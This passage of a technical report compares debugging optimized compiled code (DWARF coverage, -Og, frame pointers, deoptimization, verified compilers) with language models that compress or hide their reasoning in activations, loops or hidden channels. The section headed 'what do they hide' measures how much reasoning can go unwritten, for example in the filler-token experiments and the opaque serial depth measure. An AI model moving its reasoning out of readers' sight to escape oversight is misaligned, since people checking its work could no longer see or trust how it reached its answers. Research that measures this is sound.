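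They also measured how often local variables were available in programs compiled with recent versions of Clang and GCC at the higher optimization levels O2 and O3. On average, availability was only 15–25% of the theoretical maximum.

That maximum is probably too strict. Stinnett and Kell (2024), in *Accurate Coverage Metrics for Compiler-Generated Debugging Information*, criticize earlier measurements for counting every line of a variable's enclosing scope, including lines before the program first gives it a value. They count only the source lines on which the variable has a defined value, so that a perfect compiler could score 100%. Even on this fairer measure, with the same compilers, the median variable was readable on only 50–67% of the lines. These figures are compatible with the earlier ones, which use a different baseline and are averages rather than medians.

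In a 2026 study, Stinnett and Kell recorded every function call and return, as reconstructed from the debug information, in optimized and unoptimized runs of the same program and compared the two histories. Their test programs included the version-control system Git, the database SQLite, the video tool FFmpeg and seven standard benchmarks. Tracing a single compiled version of Git produced about 259 gibibytes of records.

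Higher optimization levels caused more mismatches, but newer compilers also did worse. On Git, Clang 18 and GCC 14, both released in 2024, produced more mismatches than Clang 13 and GCC 11, both released in 2021. Clang's increase was much larger, partly because its developers had moved one optimization, the tail call, from level O2 down to O1. This optimization turns a call at the end of a function into a jump, so the calling function disappears from the stack. DWARF has records for tail calls, but the compilers did not always write them. Stinnett and Kell interpret the trend as growing optimization without enough debug information to compensate. Despite decades of work on the format, compiler developers have not steadily closed the gap.

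### Values lost for good and values never recorded

Debuggers often print "optimized out" in place of a variable's value. The message means only that the compiler recorded no location for the variable at that point (djolertrk, 2021). The value may still be in a register, or the debugger might be able to compute it, as with x and y in f.

In such cases, developers can repair the compiler without slowing the program down. Stinnett and Kell reported four defects of this kind in LLVM and GCC, and developers had confirmed three by publication. In one, the compiler failed to write call records for certain C++ functions. These records also describe the parameters, so the debugger lost values it could have recovered.

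Most of the mismatches in their study, however, came from limits of DWARF or of how compilers customarily use it. In one example, Git calls the same function in two branches of an if statement, and Clang merges the two calls into one. The line table can give only one source position for an instruction address, whichever branch led there, so Clang records line 0, which means "no line". A richer format could choose the right line by using a variable the program still has, which could show which branch it took.

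Deleted code causes similar trouble. Another function in Git always returns 0, so Clang replaces the call with the number and leaves no record of the call. A breakpoint set in the function will never stop the program. DWARF can already record an inlined call that covers no instructions, and GCC sometimes writes such a record, but Stinnett and Kell have not seen Clang do so. GCC also supports an extension called location views, which lets a debugger step through several source lines while the program stays at one machine instruction. The extension can restore deleted code only if that code has no branches.

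Other values are gone from the machine altogether. If g has overwritten a, and f's caller has not kept it either, no expression can recover x. Stinnett and Kell argue that even this loss could in principle be avoided. The debug information could contain a complete copy of the unoptimized program, which the debugger would run on the same input. They do not expect anyone to need such an extreme solution, and they admit that the programmer would be watching a reconstruction and could miss an error that the compiler had introduced into the real program.

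Their argument also assumes that someone has kept the input. A programmer who has only the memory contents of a crashed program can't replay the run, and so can't recover the value. The measurements of variable availability don't show how much of the missing third to half can't be recovered for this reason. The evidence is more encouraging for calls, because better formats and compilers could restore most of the missing information.

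### A repair that took 25 years

Programmers may wait a long time for a remedy even after researchers have found one. Stepping through optimized code line by line is often confusing because the compiler interleaves instructions from different lines, which makes the debugger jump back and forth between them. In September 2000, *Key Instructions* (Tice and Graham, 2000) proposed that the debugger stop only at key instructions, which avoids many of the jumps. A source statement usually has one key instruction, which produces the effect the programmer cares about. For b = a, it is the instruction that stores the new value in b, not the earlier one that loads a.

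DWARF's line table has a flag that marks an instruction as a recommended place to stop, so the idea required no change to the format. But LLVM set this flag by a crude rule, essentially whenever an instruction's line number differed from the previous instruction's. *Improving optimized code line table quality* (Cazalet-Hyams, 2024) presented a better method developed at Sony and named the 2000 paper as an inspiration. LLVM (2025) documented the new feature in April, and later that year LLVM's developers turned it on by default for optimized programs compiled with Clang.

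In the new system, Clang assigns the instructions behind each assignment or branch to a numbered group and ranks them by importance. After optimization, the highest-ranking instruction left in the group receives the flag. For example, if the compiler has deleted the store in b = a, the load of a can receive the flag instead. The method is limited because each instruction can belong to only one group. In a = b = c, a single load of c serves both assignments but can substitute for only one of them. According to LLVM's documentation, the project's own debugger, LLDB, did not yet use the flag, so its users did not benefit at first.

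LLVM was first released in 2003, so its developers had less than the full 25 years to adopt the method. But the method was already public by then, and it doesn't make programs run slower. Sony finally did the work. It had a strong reason to, because it makes game consoles, and games are among the programs that Stinnett and Kell describe as unusable without optimization.

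## What else keeps fast code inspectable, and what does it cost?

Debug information can describe only the values that optimization preserves. Programmers who want more have to change the machine code, keep a second version of it, or find some other reason to trust it. Each option has a drawback, though not always slower code, and it often affects people other than those who want to inspect the code.

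### Optimizing less

The simplest remedy is to turn off the optimizations that most hinder debugging. *Add -Og optimization level* (Guenther, 2012) introduced a setting that does this in the C compiler GCC. It was meant for everyday editing, compiling and debugging. Programmers had mostly used unoptimized code for this work because even -O1, the lowest ordinary optimization level, caused debugging problems. According to the GCC manual, -Og applies the -O1 optimizations except those that may interfere with debugging.

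Clang long treated -Og as another name for -O1, until LLVM's *Enable -fextend-variable-liveness at -Og* (2025) made it keep variables alive for longer in June 2025. The compiler now adds an artificial use of each variable at the end of its scope. This use does nothing, but it makes the optimizer treat the value as needed until then.

In the variant of f that ends with "return 0", artificial uses of a, x and y at the closing brace force f to keep enough information during the call to g to recover them afterward. A programmer who pauses inside g can then usually read all three. However, f occupies registers or memory for longer and may need extra instructions to save and restore values.

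Sony developed the option for games and measured its effect with a score that Tozer (2023), in *Tuning the Og Pipeline*, describes. A script lists the value each variable should have at a range of source locations. A tool then runs the program in a debugger and counts the locations where the actual value matches, so a wrong value scores no better than a missing one. Sony's *Redefine Og/O1 and add a new level of Og* gives these results, with unoptimized code set to 1:

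| Setting | Execution time | Debuggability |
|---|---|---|
| -O1 | 0.308 | 0.424 |
| -O1 with extended lifetimes | 0.344 | 0.536 |
| -O2 | 0.251 | 0.391 |
| -O2 with extended lifetimes | 0.282 | 0.485 |

Extending variables' lifetimes made programs about 12% slower at either optimization level and raised the debuggability score by about a quarter. Sony had first reported slowdowns of 2.4% and 4.7%, but withdrew those figures after switching to another set of benchmarks. Sapienza University of Rome's *Constructing Debug-Friendly Optimization Pipelines from Individual Pass Evaluation* later reported slowdowns that were also below 12%, at about 2% for -O1 and 7.8% for -O2. The slowdown evidently depends a great deal on the programs tested.

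The Rome group also found that, at -O1, the option raised the availability of variables from 81% to 88% of its level in unoptimized code. The share of source lines where a debugger could stop hardly changed, from 64% to 65%, because keeping a value alive does not restore a line that the compiler has merged or deleted.

Recovering lost source lines requires disabling optimizations. In *Towards Threading the Needle of Debuggable Optimized Binaries*, Assaiante, Di Biasio and colleagues (2026) switched optimizations off one at a time and ranked them by how much each harmed debuggability. In Clang, inlining did the most harm, mainly because it gives later optimizations more code to rearrange, but it speeds programs up too much to give up. In follow-up measurements, turning off three other optimizations at -O2 improved a combined score for variables and lines by 14.6% and slowed programs by 3.6%.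 Some of their settings made programs both faster and easier to debug than GCC's -Og did.

Brender, Nelson and Arsenault (1998), who worked on compilers for the Alpha processor, saw little point in such compromises. They argued in *Debugging Optimized Code* that a programmer who can accept slower code for debugging may as well turn optimization off entirely. Game developers probably disagree because, in Sony's measurements, unoptimized code took four times as long as code compiled at -O2. They told Sony that they would accept a slowdown of about 5% from -O2 in return for better debugging. Extending lifetimes at -O2 slowed code by more than that in both sets of measurements, and LLVM made the option a default only at -Og.

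Developers accept these drawbacks while they work, and can still ship a fully optimized version to customers. But they can't use the more readable version to find bugs that appear only in the shipped one.

### Keeping a permanent aid in the code

Better inspectability can also make programs faster. Assaiante and colleagues used a more debuggable version of a program to record which parts ran most often, then gave that record to the compiler. The fully optimized final program ran faster because the record matched the source code better. A similar argument helped settle a long dispute over frame pointers.

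A frame pointer is a processor register that marks where the current function's data begins on the stack. On entry, each function saves its caller's frame pointer and sets the register to its own frame. The saved pointers form a chain that a tool can follow from the running function back to the start of the program. Maintaining the chain takes a few extra instructions per call and reserves one register.

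GCC's developers stopped generating frame pointers by default on 32-bit Intel processors in 2004. According to *The Return of the Frame Pointers* (Gregg, 2024), those processors had so few registers that freeing one more made a considerable difference. The developers also wanted to outperform Intel's own compiler and believed that debuggers had other ways to find the call chain. Compilers then made the same change on 64-bit processors, where it raised the number of usable registers only from 15 to 16. Eric Schrock, an engineer at Sun Microsystems, objected in 2004 that the gain hardly justified making code harder to debug.

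Debuggers could manage with DWARF's call frame information. The change mainly hurt profilers, which record a running program's call chain at short intervals to find out where it spends its time. *PEP 831*, a proposal for the Python language (Galindo Salgado, Jin and colleagues, 2026), reports that following a chain of 64 frame pointers took 116 nanoseconds, while tools that relied on DWARF took about 210 times as long on average. At 10,000 samples a second, recording the call chain uses 0.12% of a processor's time with frame pointers and up to 24% without them.

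The Linux kernel, which usually takes the samples, cannot read DWARF. It can copy part of the stack for later decoding, but for one recording this produced a 306.5 MB file, compared with 5.6 MB using frame pointers.

In June 2022, developers proposed compiling all of Fedora, a major Linux distribution, with frame pointers. *Fedora's tempest in a stack frame* (Corbet, 2023) describes the dispute that followed. In the proposers' own tests, compiling the Linux kernel took 2.4% longer, rendering an image in Blender took 2% longer, and Python programs ran up to 10% slower. Phoronix's independent benchmarks, published in *The Performance Cost To A Proposed Fedora 37 CFLAGS/CXXFLAGS Change*, also showed significant slowdowns. Red Hat's compiler specialists opposed the change throughout. The slowdown would affect every Fedora user, including those who would never run a profiler.

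Supporters pointed out that companies including Google, Meta and Netflix already ran their own systems with frame pointers. Gregg, who had introduced them at Netflix, usually measured a slowdown of less than 1%. One unusual service slowed by 10%, but its developers kept frame pointers because profiling had helped them find larger gains. Gregg says the improvements found this way range from 5% to 500%.

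Fedora's steering committee rejected the frame-pointer proposal in November 2022, then approved it six to one in January 2023. By then the proposers had exempted Python. The committee had also accepted a security option that also slowed programs, which made its earlier refusal look inconsistent. Some opponents called the second vote rigged because a supporter had reopened the matter over the holidays with little notice.

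The evidence for the benefits comes mostly from advocates and from companies with performance teams. When Fedora reviewed the decision for version 40, in the ticket *Re-evaluate -fno-omit-frame-pointer compile flag for F40*, one objector complained that nobody had shown a single improvement to Fedora from the change. The committee kept it anyway. A supporter commenting on Corbet's article had conceded that frame pointers generally make software slower, but expected them to help developers fix particular severe slowdowns. That benefit would barely show in an average across the whole distribution.

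Profiling also has to happen while the problem occurs. A developer who recompiles a program with frame pointers afterward must reproduce the conditions that made it slow, which is often impossible on a busy server. This is the strongest argument for keeping frame pointers on all the time and accepting a small slowdown.

Canonical announced a similar change for Ubuntu 24.04 in *Ubuntu performance engineering with frame pointers by default*, and also exempted Python at first. Python's original slowdown came largely from one huge function, where keeping a frame pointer forced the compiler to use longer instructions. Python's developers have since reorganized that code. Galindo Salgado and colleagues found average slowdowns of 0.1% to 2.3% on eight machines, although one benchmark still ran up to 31% slower. Python adopted frame pointers for version 3.15 in April 2026.

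Frame pointers recover the call chain but not variables or inlined functions, and a single library compiled without frame pointers can break the chain. Their use may also be temporary. The Linux kernel has replaced its own frame pointers with a compact table that it can read quickly, and developers are working on a similar format for ordinary programs. Gregg guesses that Ubuntu and Fedora will drop frame pointers again in about 2029.

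### Restoring the view on demand

Frame pointers add a cost to every run, even if nobody ever looks. Deoptimization puts more of the work off until someone does. Urs Hölzle, Craig Chambers and David Ungar introduced it in *Debugging Optimized Code with Dynamic Deoptimization* (1992) for Self, an experimental language whose programs consisted of many tiny procedures and were very slow without heavy inlining. Their system converts running optimized code into unoptimized code as follows:

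1. During compilation, the compiler selects interrupt points, mainly procedure calls and the ends of loop iterations. For each one it records which source procedures are active, how far each has progressed, and how to find their variables.
2. When the programmer asks to stop the program, it continues to the next interrupt point.
3. The system compiles unoptimized versions of the procedures that the programmer wants to debug.
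4. It reads the variables with the help of the record and creates a separate stack frame for each source procedure, including inlined ones.
5. It substitutes these frames for the optimized one, and the program continues from the same place in the unoptimized code.

Suppose the compiler has inlined f into main, and the program stops inside g. The stack then holds one frame for g and one combined frame for main and f. The record for this call lets the debugger show f as a separate procedure with a = 5, x = 10 and y = 11. For the programmer to step through the rest of f, the system must split the combined frame, but two unoptimized frames need more room and g's frame is in the way. The system therefore changes g's return address to point to the deoptimizer. When g finishes, the deoptimizer builds the two frames and lets f continue with its last line.

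The conversion works only at interrupt points because the compiler can reorder instructions freely between them. Between two interrupt points, the program may have run part of a later statement before finishing an earlier one. The source program is never in that state, so no unoptimized frame corresponds to it. Interrupt points are close enough together that the programmer does not notice the wait for the next one.

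More interrupt points would allow inspection in more places but leave less room for optimization. Brender and colleagues cite Zurawski's attempt to support inspection at every statement boundary, which severely limited almost all kinds of optimization. They thought even Self's choice of points ruled out most code motion. Hölzle, Chambers and Ungar emphasized how much the compiler could still do between the points. The two groups probably disagreed partly because they had different programs in mind. Self's tiny procedures gained most from inlining, which deoptimization can undo. The Alpha compilers also had to speed up long numerical loops, where moving code matters more.

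Some of Self's developers later worked on HotSpot, now the most widely used Java virtual machine, where deoptimization became essential to speed. Java programs can load new code while they run. If only one version of a procedure has been loaded, HotSpot may inline it wherever the program calls it. If the program later loads a second version, the inlined code may be wrong, and HotSpot has to convert any running copies back to a form it can interpret. The compiler can make optimizations that may later become invalid only because it keeps a record of how to undo them.

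Java debuggers use the same machinery, so optimization itself gives developers a reason to preserve much of the information that inspection needs. The system must keep the original program available at run time, along with an interpreter or a compiler. Programmers can still see only what is visible at the chosen points, which can mislead them. Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Java Profilers*, compared four common profilers and found that they often disagreed about which procedures took the most time. All four took samples only at such points, which do not represent the whole run evenly.

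Languages such as C++ normally have no compiler or interpreter at run time, so Microsoft's C++ Dynamic Debugging, introduced in 2025, prepares an optimized and an unoptimized version of the program in advance. *RFC: Dynamic Debugging for C++* proposes an equivalent for LLVM. When the programmer sets a breakpoint in a function, the debugger overwrites the start of the optimized function with a jump to the unoptimized one. Both versions use the same data. Functions called from the unoptimized code still run optimized unless the programmer steps into them, so most of the program keeps its speed.

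Switching to the second copy is simpler than deoptimization in Self because it normally happens on entry to a function, before there is any local state to convert. For the same reason, it cannot convert a call already in progress, so if a function is stuck in a long-running loop, the debugger has to fall back on a breakpoint in the optimized code. The second copy also doesn't help with a program that has already crashed in optimized code.

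In the LLVM prototype, the feature almost tripled the size of executable files and increased compilation work by about 15% on average (from under 2% to nearly 40%). The compiler also has to keep functions it would otherwise delete, because the unoptimized code may call them. One developer replied that the added size would rule the feature out for many large projects.

The developer of Live++, a commercial tool that can already deoptimize parts of a running program, argued that more than 95% of the extra code would go unused in a typical debugging session. He preferred to compile unoptimized functions only when needed, which saves space but requires having the compiler and the exact source code the program was built from during debugging. Cazalet-Hyams answered that game studios had tried Microsoft's version and found its drawbacks acceptable.

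Kell and Stinnett, in *Source-Level Debugging of Compiler-Optimised Code*, dispute that optimization and debugging fundamentally conflict. A program only needs to provide full optimization or full readability on demand, not both at once. In their view the real problem is lost state, which a compiler can solve by keeping a little extra information in the running program. Self does this at selected points, and Clang's extended lifetimes do it throughout a variable's scope.

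### Checking the result instead of reading it

For some programs, engineers prefer to verify the machine code in advance rather than inspect it while it runs. The aviation standard DO-178C, published in 2011, describes how to do this for airborne software. Its strictest requirements apply to Level A software, whose failure could cause a catastrophic accident.

Engineers usually measure how thoroughly their tests exercise the source code. At Level A, if the compiler adds machine code that they cannot trace to source statements, they must verify that code separately. The compiler may add a check on an array index or a loop that copies a large data structure. Engineers often compile samples of every language construct they use, with the same compiler and settings as the real program, and account for each untraceable instruction.

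The standard permits optimization, but optimized code is much harder to trace, so developers of such software have often turned optimization off. In *Formally Verified Optimizing Compilation in ACG-based Flight Control Software*, Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues (2012) replaced the usual unoptimized compilation of an Airbus program with CompCert, an optimizing C compiler, and the estimated worst-case running time fell by about 12% on average. Worst-case time matters more than typical speed in flight control because the program must always finish before its deadline.

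CompCert's developers could offer optimization here because they had proved it correct. Xavier Leroy, who led the work, described the proof in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009). Let S be a source program and C the machine code that CompCert produces from it. If S contains no undefined operation, such as writing past the end of an array, then

Behaviours(C) ⊆ Behaviours(S)

A behaviour here consists of the program's inputs and outputs and whether it terminates. The source program therefore allows everything that C can do. The theorem does not cover whether a programmer can find x and y while f is running, and CompCert may eliminate them as any other compiler would.

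Programmers can still keep particular intermediate values available after optimization by annotating them. CompCert must preserve an annotation as if it were an output, so the proof guarantees that the value remains available at that point. In the Airbus study, annotations passed information about the source program to the tool that calculated worst-case running times.

CompCert's proof took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Coq. On Leroy's benchmarks, CompCert's code ran 7% slower than GCC's at -O1 and 12% slower than at -O2, but about twice as fast as GCC's unoptimized code. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested the guarantee independently in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. They compiled huge numbers of random programs and found errors in every compiler they tested. CompCert's errors were all in parts the proof didn't cover, and they found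 none in the verified optimizations in six processor-years of testing.

The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, kept GCC and checked its output instead. They had already proved that the kernel's C code matched its specification, in a project that took about 20 person-years, including tool development. That proof assumed the compiler was correct. In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (2013), Thomas Sewell, Magnus Myreen and Gerwin Klein removed that assumption for the 9,500 lines of C the proof covered.

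The tools translate the machine code and the C code into graphs of the same form, using mathematical descriptions of the processor and the language. Automated solvers then try to prove that each machine-code function does only what its C counterpart allows. To handle loops, the tools look for a relation between the two versions that holds on every pass. This method is called translation validation because it checks the result of one compilation rather than the compiler itself.

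The method covered all of these functions when GCC compiled them at -O1, and most of them at -O2. It left out assembly code and some direct access to hardware. Developers who want the complete proof have to give up some optimization, though the method does not slow the kernel at a given optimization level. They must also repeat the check whenever the code or the compiler changes.

These checks depend on a precise statement of what the machine code should do. A compiler's source program provides one, but the source program may be wrong. In Copperman's example of a loop that writes past the end of an array, CompCert would guarantee nothing, because the source program has no defined behaviour to preserve. A programmer looking for such an error still needs a way to see what the program is doing, or a separate proof that it has no such error.

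| Practice | Cost | What it preserves | Condition it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending variable lifetimes in Clang | 2–12% slower at -O1, 8–12% at -O2 | More variable values | Developers can use a slower version for debugging |
| Disabling three harmful optimizations in Clang | 3.6% slower at -O2 | More variables and source lines | Developers know which optimizations do the damage |
| Frame pointers | Usually 0–2.4% slower, 10% or more in rare cases; all users pay | The chain of calls in live systems | Every library in the chain keeps them |
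| Deoptimization in Self and Java | Less freedom to move code; memory for records | The source-level view, at chosen points | The original program and a way to run it unoptimized remain available |
| Dynamic Debugging for C++ (LLVM prototype) | Files 190% larger; 15% more compilation work | Full debugging of selected functions | The debugger switches versions before the function starts |
| Object-code traceability under DO-178C | Engineers' time; about 12% in worst-case running time at Airbus, compared with CompCert | An explanation for machine code the compiler adds | The machine code stays close to the source |
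| CompCert | Three person-years for the proof; 7% slower than GCC at -O1, 12% at -O2 | The program's defined behaviour, plus annotated values | The source has no undefined operations |
| Translation validation of seL4 | A new check for each version; full coverage only at -O1 | Properties already proved about the C code | A precise specification and a proof for the source |

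## How do compressed and latent reasoning save computation, and what do they hide?

The compiler removed the variables x and y from the function f because the program could return the right number without storing them. A reasoning model usually needs its intermediate results, but they don't have to be in words. It can abbreviate them, keep them as activations, or work them out inside the network before it writes the next token.

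### Why written reasoning is expensive

A model calculating (17 × 6 − 12) ÷ 9 might write "Multiply 17 by 6 to get 102. Subtract 12 to get 90. Divide by 9 to get 10." This is about 25 tokens, each of which takes a full forward pass. In one pass, the network does roughly one multiplication and one addition for every active parameter, or learned number used for that token. With 27 billion active parameters, that is about 54 billion operations per token and 1.4 trillion for the whole text. Writing only "102, 90, 10", which is about five tokens, would take a fifth as many operations.

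Real tasks involve far more text. According to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), Qwen3.8 27B, a model of this size, wrote about 110,000 tokens per benchmark task, which implies about 6 quadrillion operations. The passes must also run one after another, because each token is part of the input for the next, and the average task took 38 minutes.

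Shorter reasoning does not reduce the bill in proportion, though. Inkling 2 Mini, a small model that Thinking Machines released in November 2026, wrote about 152,000 tokens per task. At 50 cents per million tokens, this text cost less than 8 cents, but the whole task cost 59 cents. The rest was for input, which in multi-step work includes earlier text that the model rereads.

Text can also carry much less information than a model's internal activations. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) estimates that one token carries about 15 bits. The activations at one layer for one token, called the hidden state, might consist of 2,560 numbers of 16 bits each, or 40,960 bits. That is about 2,700 times as much capacity, though a model need not use all of it.

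### Writing fewer words

The reward r(q, o) described earlier does not depend on the reasoning c. A length penalty changes it to

r(q, o) − λ|c|

where |c| is the number of reasoning tokens and λ is the price of each. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and λ is 0.0001. A right answer after 5,000 tokens then scores 0.5, and the same answer after 2,000 tokens scores 0.8, so training favours the shorter attempt. Beyond 10,000 tokens, a right answer scores worse than an immediate wrong guess, so too high a price discourages the model from attempting hard problems.

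Developers can also prompt a model to reason in shorthand, using only a few words per step. Silei Xu and colleagues published one such method, Chain of Draft, in 2025. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it reduced GPT-4o's average output from 205 tokens to 44, while accuracy fell from 95% to 91%.

The model still writes only text, but neither method determines what it leaves out. The model may drop only filler words such as "to get", or it may do the multiplication within a single forward pass and write just "90, 10", so a reader never sees 102. Some researchers have deliberately trained models to do this, removing written steps until the network learns to combine several in one pass.

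Abstract chain of thought, a 2026 method, goes further by adding new tokens to the model's vocabulary and training the model to reason with them. A reader can see which tokens the model writes and in what order, but nobody has assigned them meanings.

### Replacing words with vectors

Normally, a model turns the hidden state from its top layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary, chooses one token, and feeds only that token into the next pass. Coconut, which researchers at Meta introduced in December 2024, instead feeds the hidden state itself, called a continuous thought, back in as the next input. It does this several times, then returns to ordinary text.

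In the arithmetic example, an observer would see the question and the answer 10, with a few lists of numbers in between. These lists replace the sentences about 102 and 90, but they need not match them one to one. Shibo Hao, who led the work, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that a model reasoning this way can keep several possibilities open until it answers, whereas a model reasoning in text has to pick a word at each step.

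On elementary math problems, Coconut generated about a third as many tokens as a comparable model that reasoned in writing, but it got 34% right, compared with the other model's 43%. The researchers had adapted Coconut from a standard model, which had only received words as input. Hao suspected that Coconut would have done better if it had learned to reason without writing from the start.

CODI, by Zhenyi Shen and colleagues (2025), largely closed this gap in small models. It trains one network to solve each problem both in writing and with continuous thoughts, while making the network's activations just before the answer similar in both cases. In a model the size of 2019's GPT-2, CODI's continuous thoughts roughly matched the accuracy of written reasoning on such problems with about a third as many steps, none of them written down.

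Training is the main obstacle to using these methods in large models. A standard model can process all the tokens in a training text at once because the whole text already exists. Each continuous thought depends on the one before it, so the model has to compute them in sequence, and the training signal must then travel back through every pass. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) found that Coconut's time per training step grew linearly with the number of continuous thoughts. The paper's own method avoids this growth by giving the model the correct intermediate states during training, so it doesn't have to compute them in order.

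### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth adds computation between one written token and the next. In the notation of Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, a basic version works like this:

h₀ = P(x)
hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ), for r = 0, …, R − 1
y = G(h_R)

P turns the input x into a hidden state, F is a block of layers that runs R times with the same parameters, and G turns the last state into a prediction y. The model still writes every token it chooses, and each token becomes part of the next input, but it doesn't write the intermediate states h₁, h₂ and so on. With enough loops, a model could work out 102 and 90 before writing 10, or it could write out the steps as before.

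The best-known early example is Huginn, which Jonas Geiping and colleagues presented in 2025. It runs a core of four layers repeatedly between separate input and output layers. Because the number of loops varied during training, users can choose how many to run. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) reports that Huginn and a later looped model, Ouro, each with roughly three billion parameters, often match much larger standard models. But each additional loop increases the computation needed for training, because the network runs every loop and then sends the training signal back through it.

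The benefit of looping depends on what the comparison holds fixed. *Parcae* (2026) compared models with the same number of parameters and the same training compute. Some used the compute for loops and others used it for more data. The looped models scored 1.2 to 2.0 points higher on a set of benchmarks. Results are mixed when looped models are compared with standard models, whose layers all have their own parameters. Le and colleagues describe a test in which one model ran 12 layers twice and another ran 24 different layers once. The looped model scored 34.3% on mathematical word problems, compared with 29.3% for the standard model, but it was worse at predicting ordinary text. Looping seems to help with reasoning more than with storing facts.

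Some problems suit loops especially well. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) tested small models on determining whether points in a network are connected, a task where much of the work can be done in parallel. A looped model reached 99% accuracy with 6 loops, while a model that reasoned in writing reached 88% with 32 steps and needed 64 to reach 100%.

More loops bring smaller and smaller gains. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) tried up to 32 loops in models of 70 to 100 million parameters and found that quality eventually fell. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) settled on two passes through a stack of 22 layers, which takes no more memory than one pass but nearly twice the computation.

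Inkling 2 Mini loops through 12 of its 24 layers three times, so each token passes through 48 layers. It matched Qwen3.8 27B's score on Artificial Analysis's index with about 2.8 times less compute, even though it wrote 38% more text. Most of the saving comes from the model's small size rather than from looping. Looping raises the number of parameters used per token from 3.1 billion to 5.4 billion, counting repeats, so the model would have to write 43% less text just to offset the added computation. The argument for looping is that it makes such a small model good enough to compete with larger ones.

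A related research model isolates the effect better because users can change its number of loops. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) reports the model's "no-CoT time horizon", which is roughly how long a person would take to do the hardest tasks the model can manage without written reasoning. This horizon rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. The model also wrote shorter chains of thought as the number of loops grew.

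OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses recurrent depth, which means it reuses layers. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, commenting on these reports, argues that reusing layers does not by itself suppress written reasoning. A looped model may need fewer written steps, but an ordinary model with more layers may too.

### Adding a hidden channel beside the text

Several designs from the second half of 2026 keep the written chain of thought and pass hidden states along with it. In *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), the model generates each token as usual, then combines it with the top layer's hidden state to form the next input. A reader can see every token but not the hidden state combined with it. Models with one billion parameters performed about as well as standard models trained on 1.5 times as much text, and they wrote shorter reasoning with equal or better accuracy.

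Cai, Zhu and Arora (2026) showed in *The Temporal Residual* how to add such a channel to an existing model. They gave a 4.2-billion-parameter Qwen model a second stream of activations. Every part of every layer reads a weighted mixture of the two streams and writes its result to both. The second stream carries over to the next token instead of being reset. The weight for reading it starts at zero, so the modified model at first behaves exactly like the original, then gradually learns to use the new information.

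The modified model scored 5 to 13 points higher on three sets of competition problems than a standard model trained on the same data, and its solutions were 9–16% shorter. But it generated text at only 66–86% of the standard model's speed. Even the best combination of these figures, 16% fewer tokens at 86% of the speed, would save only about 2% of the time. In this implementation, the hidden channel mainly improves accuracy.

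Cai and colleagues also tested directly whether the channel can hold reasoning. They trained the model on solutions in which meaningless filler tokens replaced part of the text, then gave it GSM8K problems. It got 21% right when it answered immediately and 40% right after a thousand filler tokens. The gain disappeared when they set the carried state to zero, and a standard model with the same training gained nothing from filler, so the extra reasoning must have happened in the hidden channel. The channel was still a poor substitute for text, since the standard model solved more than 90% of the problems when it could write out its steps.

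Such feedback causes the same difficulty in training as continuous thoughts, because each token depends on the finished state of the one before. Cai and colleagues approximate the feedback by processing all the tokens in parallel over several passes, each using the previous pass's states shifted by one token. With six passes, of which only the last two send back a training signal, training takes about 2.9 times as much computation per token as usual. Using fewer passes takes less computation but can fail without warning. A version trained with two passes had the lowest error by the usual measure, yet was no more accurate than the standard model when it generated text one token at a time.

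In one reinforcement learning run, the trainer recomputed the hidden states approximately instead of using the ones the model had produced while answering, and accuracy fell from 76% to 13% within 50 steps. Storing and reusing the original states prevented the collapse.

*Attention Latent Feedback* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets each layer of a model read the results of deeper layers from the previous token. It reduced the computation needed for training by using just two parallel passes, and only in the last quarter of the model's initial training. In a four-billion-parameter model, the method raised average accuracy on 17 benchmarks from 45.1% to 47.0% and added about 1% to the computation per token.

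The largest published demonstration, WeChat AI's *Hidden Decoding at Scale*, uses parallel computation instead of feedback. The model processes four versions of each token in the same forward pass. Only the last version predicts the next token, while the other three hold intermediate computation that the model never writes out. WeChat AI added this to models with 80 billion and 617 billion parameters and improved both on all nine benchmarks it compared. The larger model rose from 89.1% to 91.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Each training batch took 4.4 times as long for the larger model, but WeChat AI needed the slower method only for the last 0.9 trillion tokens, after nearly 16 trillion tokens of ordinary training.

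### Measuring how much reasoning can stay unwritten

These designs differ in how long a chain of reasoning they allow between readable steps. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind measure this length. They break the network down into a circuit of very simple operations, called gates, rather than counting layers, because engineers disagree about what makes up a layer. A gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a simple function to one number.

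The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on its longest path from input to output, so gates that run in parallel count only once. If each gate adds two numbers, a circuit can add four numbers at depth 2 by adding two pairs at the same time and then adding the two results. Adding n numbers takes depth log₂ n, rounded up.

Many circuits can compute the same function f, so the depth of a network is that of the shallowest one:

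Depth(f) = min over circuits C of (max over paths P in C of length(P))

The definition admits only circuits whose size is polynomial in the network's number of parameters. Without this limit, any network would look shallow, because a circuit could be a giant table of every possible answer. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between points in the circuit that people can read, such as the tokens of a chain of thought.

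A small network shows how the counting works. It has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit ends with a ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Part of the network | Operations in sequence | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply (1), ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2), ReLU (1) | 4 |
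| Output | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually too hard, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated bounds of 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter model, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. The formula for the largest model is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens. At the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens, log₂ T is 17, so the length of the text accounts for only 340 of the 11,662.

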